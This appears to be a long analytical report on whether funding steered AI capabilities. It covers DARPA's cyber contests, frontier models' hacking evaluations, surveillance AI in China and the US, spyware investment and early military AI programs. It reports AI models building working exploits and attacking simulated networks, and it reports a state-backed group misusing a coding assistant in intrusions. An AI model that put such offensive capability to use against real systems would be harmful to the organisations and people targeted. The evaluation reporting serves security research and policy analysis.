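DARPA launched its first contest in 2013 and held the final in Las Vegas in August 2016. More than 100 teams entered, and seven machines reached the final. Without human help, the machines had to find flaws in software written for the contest, repair their own copies and look for weaknesses in their opponents' copies. DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) reports that Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won $2 million, and that the next two teams won $1 million and $750,000. The program manager, Mike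 Walker, compared the event to the Wright brothers' first flight. Mayhem played against human teams at a hacking contest the same week and came last.

David Brumley co-founded the winner, ForAllSecure, in 2012, before DARPA launched the contest, so the prize didn't create the company. It raised at least $36 million, including $21 million in 2022, and later renamed itself Mayhem Security. CRN's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security To Boost Autonomous App Testing* reports that it had 11 employees when Bugcrowd, which pays outside hackers to test its customers' software, bought it in late 2025. Bugcrowd told SecurityWeek that the purchase had nearly doubled its own valuation, previously reported at over $1 billion. It didn't disclose the price, so outsiders can't tell whether Mayhem's investors did well.

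The contest had a more visible effect on people. DARPA's program summary, *CGC*, lists a lasting research community among the program's aims, and some of the 2016 prize-winners came back for the next contest. Shellphish, which finished third in 2016, reached the final again. Tyler Nighswander, a member of the 2016 winning team, returned with the security company Theori.

The 2016 machines had no language models, and their targets were much simpler than ordinary commercial software. Prizes and venture money kept the field going, but the next big advance came after AI companies built models that could read and write code.

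### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA announced its second contest in 2023. DARPA's *AIxCC* puts the total prize money at $29.5 million. Small businesses received $7 million of it at the start, seven finalists got $2 million each in August 2024, and the top three got $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million in August 2025. ARPA-H, a sister agency for health research, committed $20 million to the prizes and to getting the technology into use (ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*).

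This time the organisers planted new flaws in copies of real open-source programs and left seven systems to work on them for about 143 hours without human help. A successful patch earned up to six points and proof of a flaw only two (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). The program manager, Andrew Carney, had seen plenty of work on finding flaws and wanted to reward repairs.

The winner was Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, came second and Theori third. Together the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, but DARPA has published two sets of percentages:

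| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, as first announced | Final, as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |

An editor's note on DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) says the contest's administrator recounted the planted flaws and got 63, which raised both percentages although the systems' results had not changed. The release also mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the teams identified. The teams patched 80% of the flaws they identified.

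The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, and the teams had patched 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched.

DARPA's most quoted figure is a cost of about $152 per successful task. Carney's slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, show that a task could be a proof, a patch, an assessment of someone else's report, or a correct grouping of these. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and models in the final, which at $152 each would be about 2,360 successful tasks. Many of these must have concerned the same flaws. At least one team patched 43 of the planted flaws, and dividing the spending by 43 gives about $8,300 per flaw. That is still cheap compared with months of an expert's time, but it leaves out two years of salaries.

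### How much the contest added to the models

Contestants relied on models that companies had built for other purposes. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits to help the finalists develop their systems. According to Carney's slides, each team's three most-used models all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Two teams adapted open-source models, but only one used its adapted model in the final.

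Many contestants hadn't expected the models to help much. They thought traditional program analysis would win, says Kathleen Fisher, who ran the DARPA office responsible, in DARPA's podcast *AIxCC* (2025). The contest gave them money and a deadline to test the models, and they changed their minds. Without DARPA's funding, specialists might have taken longer to do so.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing what the contest itself added. They gave the 63 planted flaws to Claude Code, a general programming tool with no special security design, running an Anthropic model from February 2025. It correctly patched 33 of them at a total model cost of about $120. A simple patching agent designed for security work correctly patched 31. Between them, the two agents repaired 36.

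The contest systems repaired 27 of those 36 flaws and another 16 that neither agent could. The comparison favors the agents because the researchers gave them proof of each flaw and didn't require them to run unattended for a week. But it also understates what a general tool could do by the end of 2025, since newer models were already available. Several of the researchers, including Team Atlanta's leader, had worked on the winning system, so they had little reason to make the simple agents look good.

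To compare how well flaws could be found, the researchers ran a fuzzer, a standard program that feeds software vast numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The contest systems found 22 that it missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that improvement to language models. DARPA's money therefore seems to have paid mainly for valuable work on harder repairs and on turning commercial models into systems that could work unattended, rather than for creating the underlying skill.

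### Prizes for repairing real software

After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real software. When the offer ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA paid out $830,000, an average of $10,000 per vulnerability.

About 40% of the money went unspent, while the tools were free to download and plenty of software needed fixing. Nighswander said that some operators of critical infrastructure didn't understand how the systems would work for them, some trusted their own staff, and others couldn't get permission. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five such operators. This supports the customer view, because many of the intended users didn't adopt a working capability that a funder had already paid for.

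In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations that September and had broken into a few of them. Claude Code is a commercial programming tool, so this early use of AI in real attacks didn't depend on software developed for contests.

### Hacking skill in general-purpose models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has tracked their hacking skill since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and 50% by the time of the report.

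AISI also estimates the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat even the faster trend. It also cites data from the evaluation group METR that imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering in general. If hacking were a separate skill that depended on separate money, it would be a coincidence that hacking and general software engineering improved at almost the same rate.

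The two companies describe their training differently. Carlini and colleagues write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," and say its hacking skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. According to SecurityBrief Asia, OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, to identify vulnerabilities. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that it met the threshold.

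Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, at turning known flaws into attacks. In an Anthropic test using flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, when given little more than the code and a one-paragraph instruction. The thousand runs that produced this finding and several dozen others cost less than $20,000.

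AISI's results are more useful for comparing the companies, because the same testers examined both models. On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6% (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours, GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in six. These networks were easier targets than a well-run company's would be. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that they had no active defenders and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

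A company that says it didn't train specifically for hacking did about as well as one that says it did, at least for an earlier model. This is fairly good evidence that hacking ability is a by-product of other training, though the evidence would be stronger if either company published its training data. Even without explicit training for hacking, the skill may still come from coding practice that the companies chose to pay for.

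### Did the contests get there first?

The contests came first in some respects, but usually not by much. At the semifinal in August 2024, Team Atlanta's system found a real flaw in SQLite, a database program used in most phones. That November, Google announced that its own AI system, Big Sleep, had found a more serious flaw in the same program. Google had chosen SQLite partly because of Team Atlanta's discovery, so the contest influenced at least one rival.

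The final in August 2025 came eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI was by then finalising a similar model for a small group of companies. The two developers had reached nearly the same point at nearly the same time, as they did with the cryptographic findings that both later withheld.

The contests were also tiny compared with what AI companies spent:

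| Money | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Grand Challenge prizes | 2016 | $3.75m |
| Venture money for ForAllSecure | To 2022 | At least $36m |
| AI Cyber Challenge prizes | 2023–2025 | $29.5m |
| Credits donated to finalists by three AI companies | 2024–2025 | $1.05m |
| Follow-on prizes paid | 2025–2026 | $0.83m |
| OpenAI credits for cyber defence | February 2026 | $10m |
| Anthropic credits for Mythos Preview partners | April 2026 | Up to $100m |
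| Anthropic donations to open-source groups | April 2026 | $4m |

Anthropic's computing bill for 2025, about $6.8 billion, was about 230 times the prize money in DARPA's second contest. The bill covered every skill its models had, so it doesn't show what hacking alone cost, but the gap is large enough that the prizes probably didn't determine when the models became good at hacking. Without DARPA, general-purpose models would probably have reached the same level within months of when they did. Free systems designed mainly to repair software flaws would probably have taken longer, because nobody else was offering millions of dollars for them.

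AI models could already hack when the largest dedicated sums arrived. Money also followed a technology that already worked at the start of the AI boom. Anthropic offered its credits to help partners find flaws before similar models became widely available. In June 2026 OpenAI released an improved GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its model for trusted defenders (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Patch Security Flaws*, 2026).

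Late money can still change how much a capability gets used. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits, but can't tell how much better the model was at finding flaws, because spending on the search had also jumped. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, it found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already used other AI tools, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that this one found more.

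Former contestants were also unimpressed. Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now." He and his colleagues sell or give away competing tools, but the curl result suggests that their view has some merit for finding flaws, though less for exploiting them.

### Security start-ups and the shortage of repairs

Companies have mostly offered venture investors products that find flaws. In June 2025, XBOW raised $75 million for software that attacks customers' websites to expose weak points, and Horizon3.ai raised $100 million for a similar product that tests company networks. Such a product suits venture investors well, because a customer can see within days whether it has found anything. Theori now sells its contest system too. Trail of Bits decided against selling its own, saying this would fundamentally change the company.

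Two funding rounds are too few to show a trend, and many security firms both find and fix flaws. The figure of $8.4 billion for private investment in AI cybersecurity in 2025 doesn't separate money for finding flaws from money for fixing them. Still, there is a good economic reason to expect funding to be biased toward finding them. A company may pay a researcher from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw, and spyware makers will pay for one because nobody has fixed it. The person who repairs an open-source program is often a volunteer, and the millions of people who benefit pay nothing.

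Anthropic's spring program had some of the same imbalance. It offered up to $100 million in credits but only $4 million in donations to groups that maintain open-source software, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Partners could also use the credits for repairs, so the imbalance was probably smaller than 25 to 1. Still, when Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. That count came after about a month of testing, and Anthropic was having people check serious reports before sending them out.

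Flaws can get fixed much faster when the code's owner searches for them. OpenAI says that users of Codex Security, its tool for checking code, have marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed since March 2026, and that the system has automatically judged over 500,000 to be fixed. OpenAI doesn't say what share of all findings that is, or how many were serious. But a company that pays for such a tool has already decided to spend money on its own software, unlike a volunteer with a backlog of messages.

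Repairs are also harder to check, so money isn't the whole explanation. A crash is enough to prove that a flaw exists, but automatic tests can't prove that a patch is right. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that passed every automatic check were wrong when people read them. Some only hid the symptom, and others changed what the program did. Funding for repair therefore has to cover human reviewers as well as models.

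The shortage matters because defenders have only a limited head start. Suppose a restricted model can find N serious flaws, maintainers can repair g of them a month, and a freely available model with the same skill arrives after L months. The number still open to anyone by then is

N − gL

or zero, if the repairs finish sooner. With 6,000 flaws, 500 repairs a month and a six-month lead, 3,000 remain. Doubling the budget for finding wouldn't help much, since the maintainers are already fully occupied, although it might help them choose which to repair first. Doubling the number of repairs would clear the list.

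Six months may be optimistic. AISI found that freely downloadable models lagged the best models by six to ten months on hacking tasks in 2025, and that the gap had narrowed by early 2026. It cautions that these findings don't predict how soon downloadable models will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

### What would settle the question

An AI company could train two versions of a model on the same data, except with security exercises and writing about hacking removed for one of them. If both were equally good at hacking, the skill would be a by-product of general training. If the filtered version were much worse at hacking but programmed just as well, dedicated training would matter, and so would its funding. The company could start with small models to save money, but skills that appear only in large models would need a larger test.

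Researchers could measure what DARPA's money added by planting new flaws in real software, then having a contest system and an ordinary programming tool find and repair them using the same model and budget. All seven finalists have published their systems, so the test needs no secret data. If the contest systems did much better, that would mean the prizes paid for something that better models hadn't already replaced.

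The effect of the 2026 spending is the easiest to test. Someone could give an older model, such as Opus 4.6, the same budget and the same unpatched code that Anthropic's partners gave Mythos Preview. If the older model found most of the same flaws, defenders could have found them months earlier had someone paid for the search.

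## Did investors or state buyers steer surveillance AI?

The people monitored with surveillance AI rarely buy or sell it, so most of the harm falls on outsiders. Private investors paid for much of its development, but police forces and intelligence agencies are the main customers for its most intrusive forms. The best evidence on how much these customers influenced that development comes from China, where firms must register new software and a government database lists public contracts.

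### Chinese police contracts

Training facial recognition software takes a very large number of face images, preferably showing the same people from several angles. Chinese police have such images because they run networks of street cameras. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether firms that worked for the police then made more products for other customers. In August 2018, for example, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A firm with access to that many images might also be able to make software that tracks shoppers in a store.

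The researchers found 7,837 Chinese firms that made facial recognition software and matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They classed a contract from police or another public security agency as data-rich if the local authorities had already bought more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and as data-scarce otherwise. They used only each firm's first contract, because later ones could depend on how well the firm had done the first job.

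They then counted each firm's software releases before and after the contract, and trained a neural network to sort the products by intended customer. Any police contract brings a firm money and prestige, and the firm may have been growing anyway. So to isolate the effect of the footage, the researchers subtracted the change in releases after a data-scarce contract from the change after a data-rich one.

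| First police contract | Extra commercial products over three years | Extra government products over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Data-scarce | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Data-rich | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Difference | 1.9 | 2.9 |

The difference of 1.9 commercial products is about 20% of what these firms had made before the contract, and could be between about 0.8 and 2.9 products given the margin of error. The two groups' output had been growing at similar rates before they won the contracts, which makes it more likely that the contracts caused the difference.

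The commercial increase after a data-scarce contract was about three-quarters as large as after a data-rich one. That increase could have come from cash, prestige or the smaller amount of footage, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

### Payment in data

Access to capital didn't seem to explain the effect of data-rich contracts. Those contracts might have been worth more money, but the estimate hardly changed when Beraja and colleagues adjusted for each contract's value, local income and the tasks involved. Prestige didn't explain the result either, because it also held for subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract. Leaving out contracts from a firm's home province, where it was most likely to have political connections, made no real difference.

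The state therefore seems to have given these firms data as well as money. The bidding is consistent with this, since more firms competed for data-rich contracts and asked for less money. The researchers treat this as a sign that stronger firms sought out such contracts, but firms that valued the footage would also be expected to bid this way. A founder of a leading Chinese AI company said in 2019, "Government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us."

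A firm can also use the same data for several products at once, which it can't do with money. The same footage can help train both a police system and shop software, while a programmer can only work on one at a time. A venture fund could have paid for more programmers, but it couldn't have given a firm access to police cameras.

The study's main weakness is that it infers firms' access to footage from the number of cameras nearby, without observing which footage they received or whether they could reuse it. It also counts products without showing how good they were, and the neural network identified the intended customer correctly only about 72% of the time. The paper's figures for capital are inconsistent. Its summary table shows firms with data-rich contracts as better capitalised than the others ($35 million against $20 million), while a footnote shows them as much worse off ($13 million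 against $61 million). This inconsistency probably doesn't overturn the result, which held after an adjustment for firms' age, capital and earlier funding rounds.

### Do the purchases work?

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used many of the same records to study why the police buy facial recognition and whether it helps them keep control. They added records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats that an automated database had collected from news reports between 2014 and 2020.

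Police in Chinese prefectures (districts below the level of a province) bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, police purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. That is very roughly 0.7 more contracts for 18 more events, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter. A change in the local economy, for example, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from thunder, rain and other weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

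The purchases also seem to have reduced later unrest. Weather that encouraged or discouraged protest affected unrest about a quarter less in places where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition. This result is statistically borderline in the simplest analysis, though firmer in some others. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

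News reports are an awkward measure of unrest, because successful censorship and successful policing would both reduce the number of reports. Beraja and colleagues found similar levels of unrest in counts from Radio Free Asia, which is somewhat reassuring. They say they can't observe officials' motives directly, and they don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

Firms gained from these purchases too. Those that won their first police contract after a quarter of above-median unrest released about ten more products over the next two years, an increase of 49%. Around half of the extra products were commercial. These firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting, although exports were rare, with only 176 deals among all 7,837 firms.

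Money seems to matter more in this study. Firms with police contracts released 9.8 more products than firms with contracts from other public bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. Adjusting for firm size and contract value cut the gap to 4.0, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When the researchers used unrest predicted from the weather, the same adjustment cut the gap from 7.5 to 4.1, which was still significant. They object that the adjustment removes part of a contract's effect, because cash is one of its benefits. That objection is fair if the aim is to measure the whole effect, but firm size and contract value may still account for around half of the advantage. The earlier study ruled out cash only as the reason data-rich police contracts had a larger effect than data-scarce ones.

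### When American investors had to leave

Neither study shows what would have happened if private investors had refused to back these firms. The case of SenseTime, one of China's largest facial recognition companies, partly answers that question. In December 2021, a week before its planned listing in Hong Kong, the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in it, citing the use of its technology against Uyghurs. SenseTime postponed the listing, then went ahead without American investors and raised about $740 million before the end of the month, much of it from Chinese state-backed investors.

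One group of investors refused, which therefore delayed SenseTime by about two weeks. This only partly supports the customer view, because the Chinese state was both an important customer and a willing investor. A firm with only private backers might have had a harder time.

### In-Q-Tel and Palantir

American intelligence agencies can also invest in their suppliers. In 1999 the CIA helped set up In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that takes small stakes in start-ups whose products the agencies might use. Its best-known investment is Palantir, which Peter Thiel and others founded in 2003. Palantir's early software let analysts search and connect records held in separate databases. It wasn't AI in today's sense, but the company later added AI to the same kind of product.

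Several leading venture firms reportedly turned Palantir down. Thiel and his fund put in about $30 million of the early money, and In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investor, put in about $2 million. But In-Q-Tel introduced Palantir's engineers to intelligence analysts, who tried the software and told them what to change. The CIA was reportedly the company's only customer until 2008.

Thiel could probably have paid In-Q-Tel's share himself, but he couldn't have given Palantir's engineers regular access to the CIA's analysts. As in China, the state's most valuable contribution may not have been money. Thiel's money was important too, since few investors would have waited years for a start-up with one secretive customer. Palantir's revenue reached about $4.5 billion in 2025, with a little over half coming from governments. The company also supplies Maven, a system that helps the American military choose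 targets.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI had investors and a working product before it decided whom to sell to. The company copied photographs of faces from social media and other websites, and built a tool that compares a new photograph with all of them. Peter Thiel lent the founders $200,000 in 2017. By the end of that year the tool worked, and they considered selling it to hotels, security guards and people who wanted to check a babysitter before settling on the police. When the *New York Times* revealed the company's existence in January 2020, more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using the tool within the previous year. Clearview had raised about $7 million by then, and raised another $30 million in 2021.

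These are tiny sums for a tool that could identify strangers from a photograph. David Scalzo, whose firm was an early investor, told the newspaper that technology can't be banned, even if it might lead to a dystopian future. He may have been right that others would build such a tool. PimEyes, a face search site open to the public, started around the same time as Clearview, and Google's chairman had said in 2011 that the company had built something similar and held it back. Without Clearview's investors, the police might have had to wait a year or two for another supplier.

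The law has restricted who Clearview can sell to more than it has restricted the company's database. In May 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit from the American Civil Liberties Union by agreeing to stop selling database access to most private companies in the United States. It could still sell to police outside Illinois, so the settlement made government agencies even more important to its business. The database kept growing, and it holds more than 60 billion facial images, according to National Law Review.

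A separate group of lawsuits shows that a start-up's investors may have little to fear from the courts. The plaintiffs accused Clearview of breaking an Illinois law on biometric data and similar laws elsewhere. Judge David Hamilton, in *Clearview AI Inc. Opinion 7.13.26* (2026), wrote that early settlement talks failed because Clearview was "an undercapitalized start-up" that couldn't make a large, immediate payment. The two sides therefore agreed to give the people in the photographs a stake in the company. Biometric Update reports that the stake entitled them and their lawyers to 23% of Clearview's value if the company listed on a stock market or was sold. Biometric Update's *Clearview takes fresh legal hits over Canada class action, UK fine* cites one estimate that the stake was worth $51.75 million, which implies that the whole company was worth about $225 million.

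The settlement would have given people a financial interest in the success of the company they had sued for using their faces. Wainer points out in *Take It at Face Value* that Clearview's success depends on the same privacy harms they sued over. According to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025), a bipartisan group of states objected that the deal did nothing to stop Clearview from using people's biometric data. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that represented two objectors, argued that class members would in effect have to endorse the activity they considered unlawful.

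A district judge approved the deal in March 2025, but an appeals court threw it out in July 2026. ISBA's *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026) reports that the appeals judges objected to the settlement process but raised no substantive objection to the equity stake or the lack of an order against Clearview. A revised settlement could therefore still let Clearview keep operating.

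Clearview faces a bigger threat abroad. The British data regulator fined it £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. Clearview is still contesting the case, arguing that its technology doesn't monitor behaviour (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The company also says that an order to delete data could end its business. If so, such an order would worry investors far more than a fine.

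An investor has also pushed Clearview closer to the state. Hal Lambert, an early backer, became joint chief executive early in 2025 and said he hoped to win more business from the new Trump administration. That September, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reportedly signed a $3.75 million contract with the company. Cushing and Masnick, of the blog Techdirt, still listed ICE among Clearview's customers in July 2026. Investors funded the tool before it had a market, but government agencies have since become the customers they most want to please.

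### Investing in spyware while Washington restricts it

Spyware secretly takes over a phone and gives whoever installed it access to messages, the camera and the microphone. Most of it doesn't need AI, but it relies on unpatched flaws of the kind that AI models now find. It also nearly fits the test case proposed earlier, a product that gains investors while a government is restricting the trade.

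*Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, counted 31 American investors in spyware in 2024. The previous edition counted 12, or 11 after the researchers later removed the defence company L3Harris, which didn't fit their definition of an investor. The United States had the most investors of any country in the sample. Israel had 26 and Italy had 12, according to The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024*.

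The count covers only the companies and investors that the researchers could find, in a trade where companies hide who owns them. It also doesn't reflect how much each investor spent, so a small shareholder counts as much as a firm that buys a whole company.

American investors have bought or funded several spyware makers. In late 2024 AE Industrial Partners, a private equity firm in Florida, bought Paragon, the Israeli maker of the Graphite spyware. In early 2025 Integrity Partners invested in the company behind Candiru, another Israeli spyware product. The Commerce Department had added Candiru's maker to its Entity List in 2021, which restricts exports of American technology to the company but doesn't prohibit Americans from investing in it. NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware, was added at the same time, and in October 2025 it confirmed that a group of American investors had bought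 it.

This investment cannot explain why governments first used spyware. Graham and colleagues trace resellers of Pegasus in Mexico back to at least 2011. American money arrived when the product already worked and had customers, so it has more effect on which companies survive and grow than on when the capability came into use.

The test is also imperfect because the US government restricted particular companies, while many governments and some American agencies could still buy spyware. Paragon signed a contract with ICE in the last months of the Biden administration. Investors may have expected the customers to outlast the restrictions. *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Paragon and REDLattice, the American company that AE Industrial Partners had merged it with, had combined revenue of $267 million in the year to June 2026, up 29%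 from a year earlier.

### Does American ownership weaken or strengthen control?

Graham and colleagues argue that these investors undermine American policy by funding companies the government is trying to constrain. Uren (2025) argues nearly the opposite in *Good News*, saying that American owners want government contracts and fear sanctions, so Washington can influence a company it would otherwise have to punish from a distance.

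The disagreement depends partly on how much an owner could lose. Suppose a spyware company is worth $500 million and sanctions would destroy $300 million of that. An abusive customer brings in $6 million of profit. If serving that customer creates more than a 2% chance of sanctions, an owner who cares only about money should drop the customer. A small foreign company with little American business has less to lose, so the threat of sanctions would deter it less.

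Paragon's record gives some support to each view. Before it was sold, the company had reportedly drawn up a list of about 35 countries it could sell to without US objection. But in January 2025 WhatsApp revealed that attackers had used Paragon's spyware against about 90 WhatsApp users, and journalists and activists came forward as targets. Paragon then cut ties with the Italian government, reportedly because Italy had broken a contract term against targeting such people. Uren thinks Paragon was trying to limit abuse, but it isn't clear that the company would have acted if WhatsApp hadn't exposed the targeting.

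Ownership is also useful for control only to the extent that the US government is willing to use it. If the government doesn't mind what a customer does, or is itself the customer, the chance of sanctions is close to zero, which changes the owner's incentives. Uren acknowledges having seen no convincing evidence that the Trump administration considers abusive spyware a priority, so relying on ownership for control seems rather optimistic.

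Advocacy groups and investors can put pressure on the owners. *Beware of spyware* (Khan and Oribhabor, 2026) describes how the digital rights group Access Now wrote to four pension funds in September 2026 about their investments in AE Industrial Partners. On the same day, REDLattice announced a plan to list on the Nasdaq stock exchange by merging with a company already listed there. Jen Roberts, one of the Atlantic Council researchers, told Smalley that a listing would force Paragon to disclose more and give shareholders "real levers", but that it "isn't a good sign" for policymakers who want to limit the spread of spyware.

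Courts have started to punish some sellers, though slowly. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, and three other executives linked to the company, which sold the Predator spyware. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that one of the victims, the journalist Thanasis Koukakis, had waited almost five years for a ruling. The European Parliament called in 2023 for a fund to cover victims' legal costs, but it still didn't exist by November 2026. As long as victims have to pay for years of litigation themselves, investors can expect most of them to give up.

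### Is most computer vision research about surveillance?

Investors and police can only pay for products that the underlying science makes possible. Two studies of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, seem to reach very different conclusions about how much of that science is about watching people.

Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues published a study in *Nature* in 2025 that collected more than 19,000 papers from a leading vision conference and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, which carries the journal's press release, reports that in a random sample of 100, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology,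 put visual surveillance at only 5.5% of the field.

| | Kalluri and colleagues | Acharya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | One leading conference, 1990–2020 | About 260,000 in English, 2015–2019 |
| Method for the main figure | Close analysis of a random sample of 100 | A program that searched titles and abstracts |
| What counts | Extracting data about people, including their bodies and the spaces they use | Naming one of six tasks, such as face recognition or crowd counting |
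| Share | 90% | 5.5% |

A sample of 100 is small, but even allowing for sampling error, the true share is unlikely to be below about 80%. Most of the gap between the two studies comes from their definitions. A paper on detecting objects in street scenes, including pedestrians, would count in the *Nature* study but not in the Georgetown one, because Acharya and colleagues excluded general-purpose tasks. Common general-purpose tasks appeared in about half of the 2019 vision papers that the program could classify, so Acharya and colleagues call their figure conservative.

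The 90% figure is better evidence of how much research *could* help surveillance, and the 5.5% figure of how much openly aims at tasks closely tied to it. Neither supports Scimex's headline that most computer vision research is "for spying on people". A method for tracking limbs might help physiotherapists as well as police. Kalluri and colleagues have stronger evidence in the patents. The number of papers that fed into surveillance-related patents grew fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, although the field's overall growth presumably explains some of that.

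The Georgetown figures also allow a rough test of whether state buyers steered research. Chinese police bought increasing amounts of facial recognition between 2015 and 2019, but surveillance tasks made up 6% of Chinese vision papers in both years. That share should have risen if police demand had redirected Chinese vision research as a whole. Surveillance's share of vision papers was 4% in the United States and the European Union in 2019, and between 7% and 8% in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

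There are signs of a change within surveillance research. The number of papers on recognising the same person across different cameras, which is useful to anyone running a citywide camera network, roughly quadrupled from 150 in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019. Chinese researchers wrote 56% of the papers published over that period. These figures leave out papers in Chinese and firms' unpublished work, so police demand could have had a larger effect than they show. But judging by published research, Chinese state buyers seem to have influenced what firms made from computer vision more than what most of the field studied.

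## Can money alone bring autonomous weapons into use?

Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent just over $1 billion on Strategic Computing, a programme meant to produce machines that could see, reason and understand speech. Its three military goals were a driverless vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots and a planning system for navy commanders (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). The navy got two working systems. DARPA cancelled the other two projects before they met their goals, although the pilot's assistant had delivered some useful components.

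None of the three was a weapon, but a weapon that drives itself and picks its own targets would need the same skills. Governments usually define an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. By that definition the US Navy already had one, the Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980 and can detect incoming missiles and shoot them down by itself. It is fairly easy for a machine to pick out a missile flying fast towards a ship over open water, and much harder for it to pick out a dirt road.

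### The army's driverless vehicle

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to pay for better chips, computers and AI software and see what uses emerged. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, insisted on specific military products because he doubted that Congress would fund the programme without them and thought they would drive the research. Engineers therefore began building the vehicle while others were still trying to invent the technology it needed.

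DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second. The computers of 1983 managed 30 to 40 million, so they had to become roughly 250 to 3,300 times faster. If computing speed doubles every two years, which is a common rule of thumb, closing a gap of G times takes

2 × log₂ G years

That gives 16 to 23 years, or between 1999 and 2006. The computer also had to shrink to between a tenth and a ten-thousandth of its weight, size and power use. DARPA spent heavily on machines with many processors working together, hoping to get there sooner.

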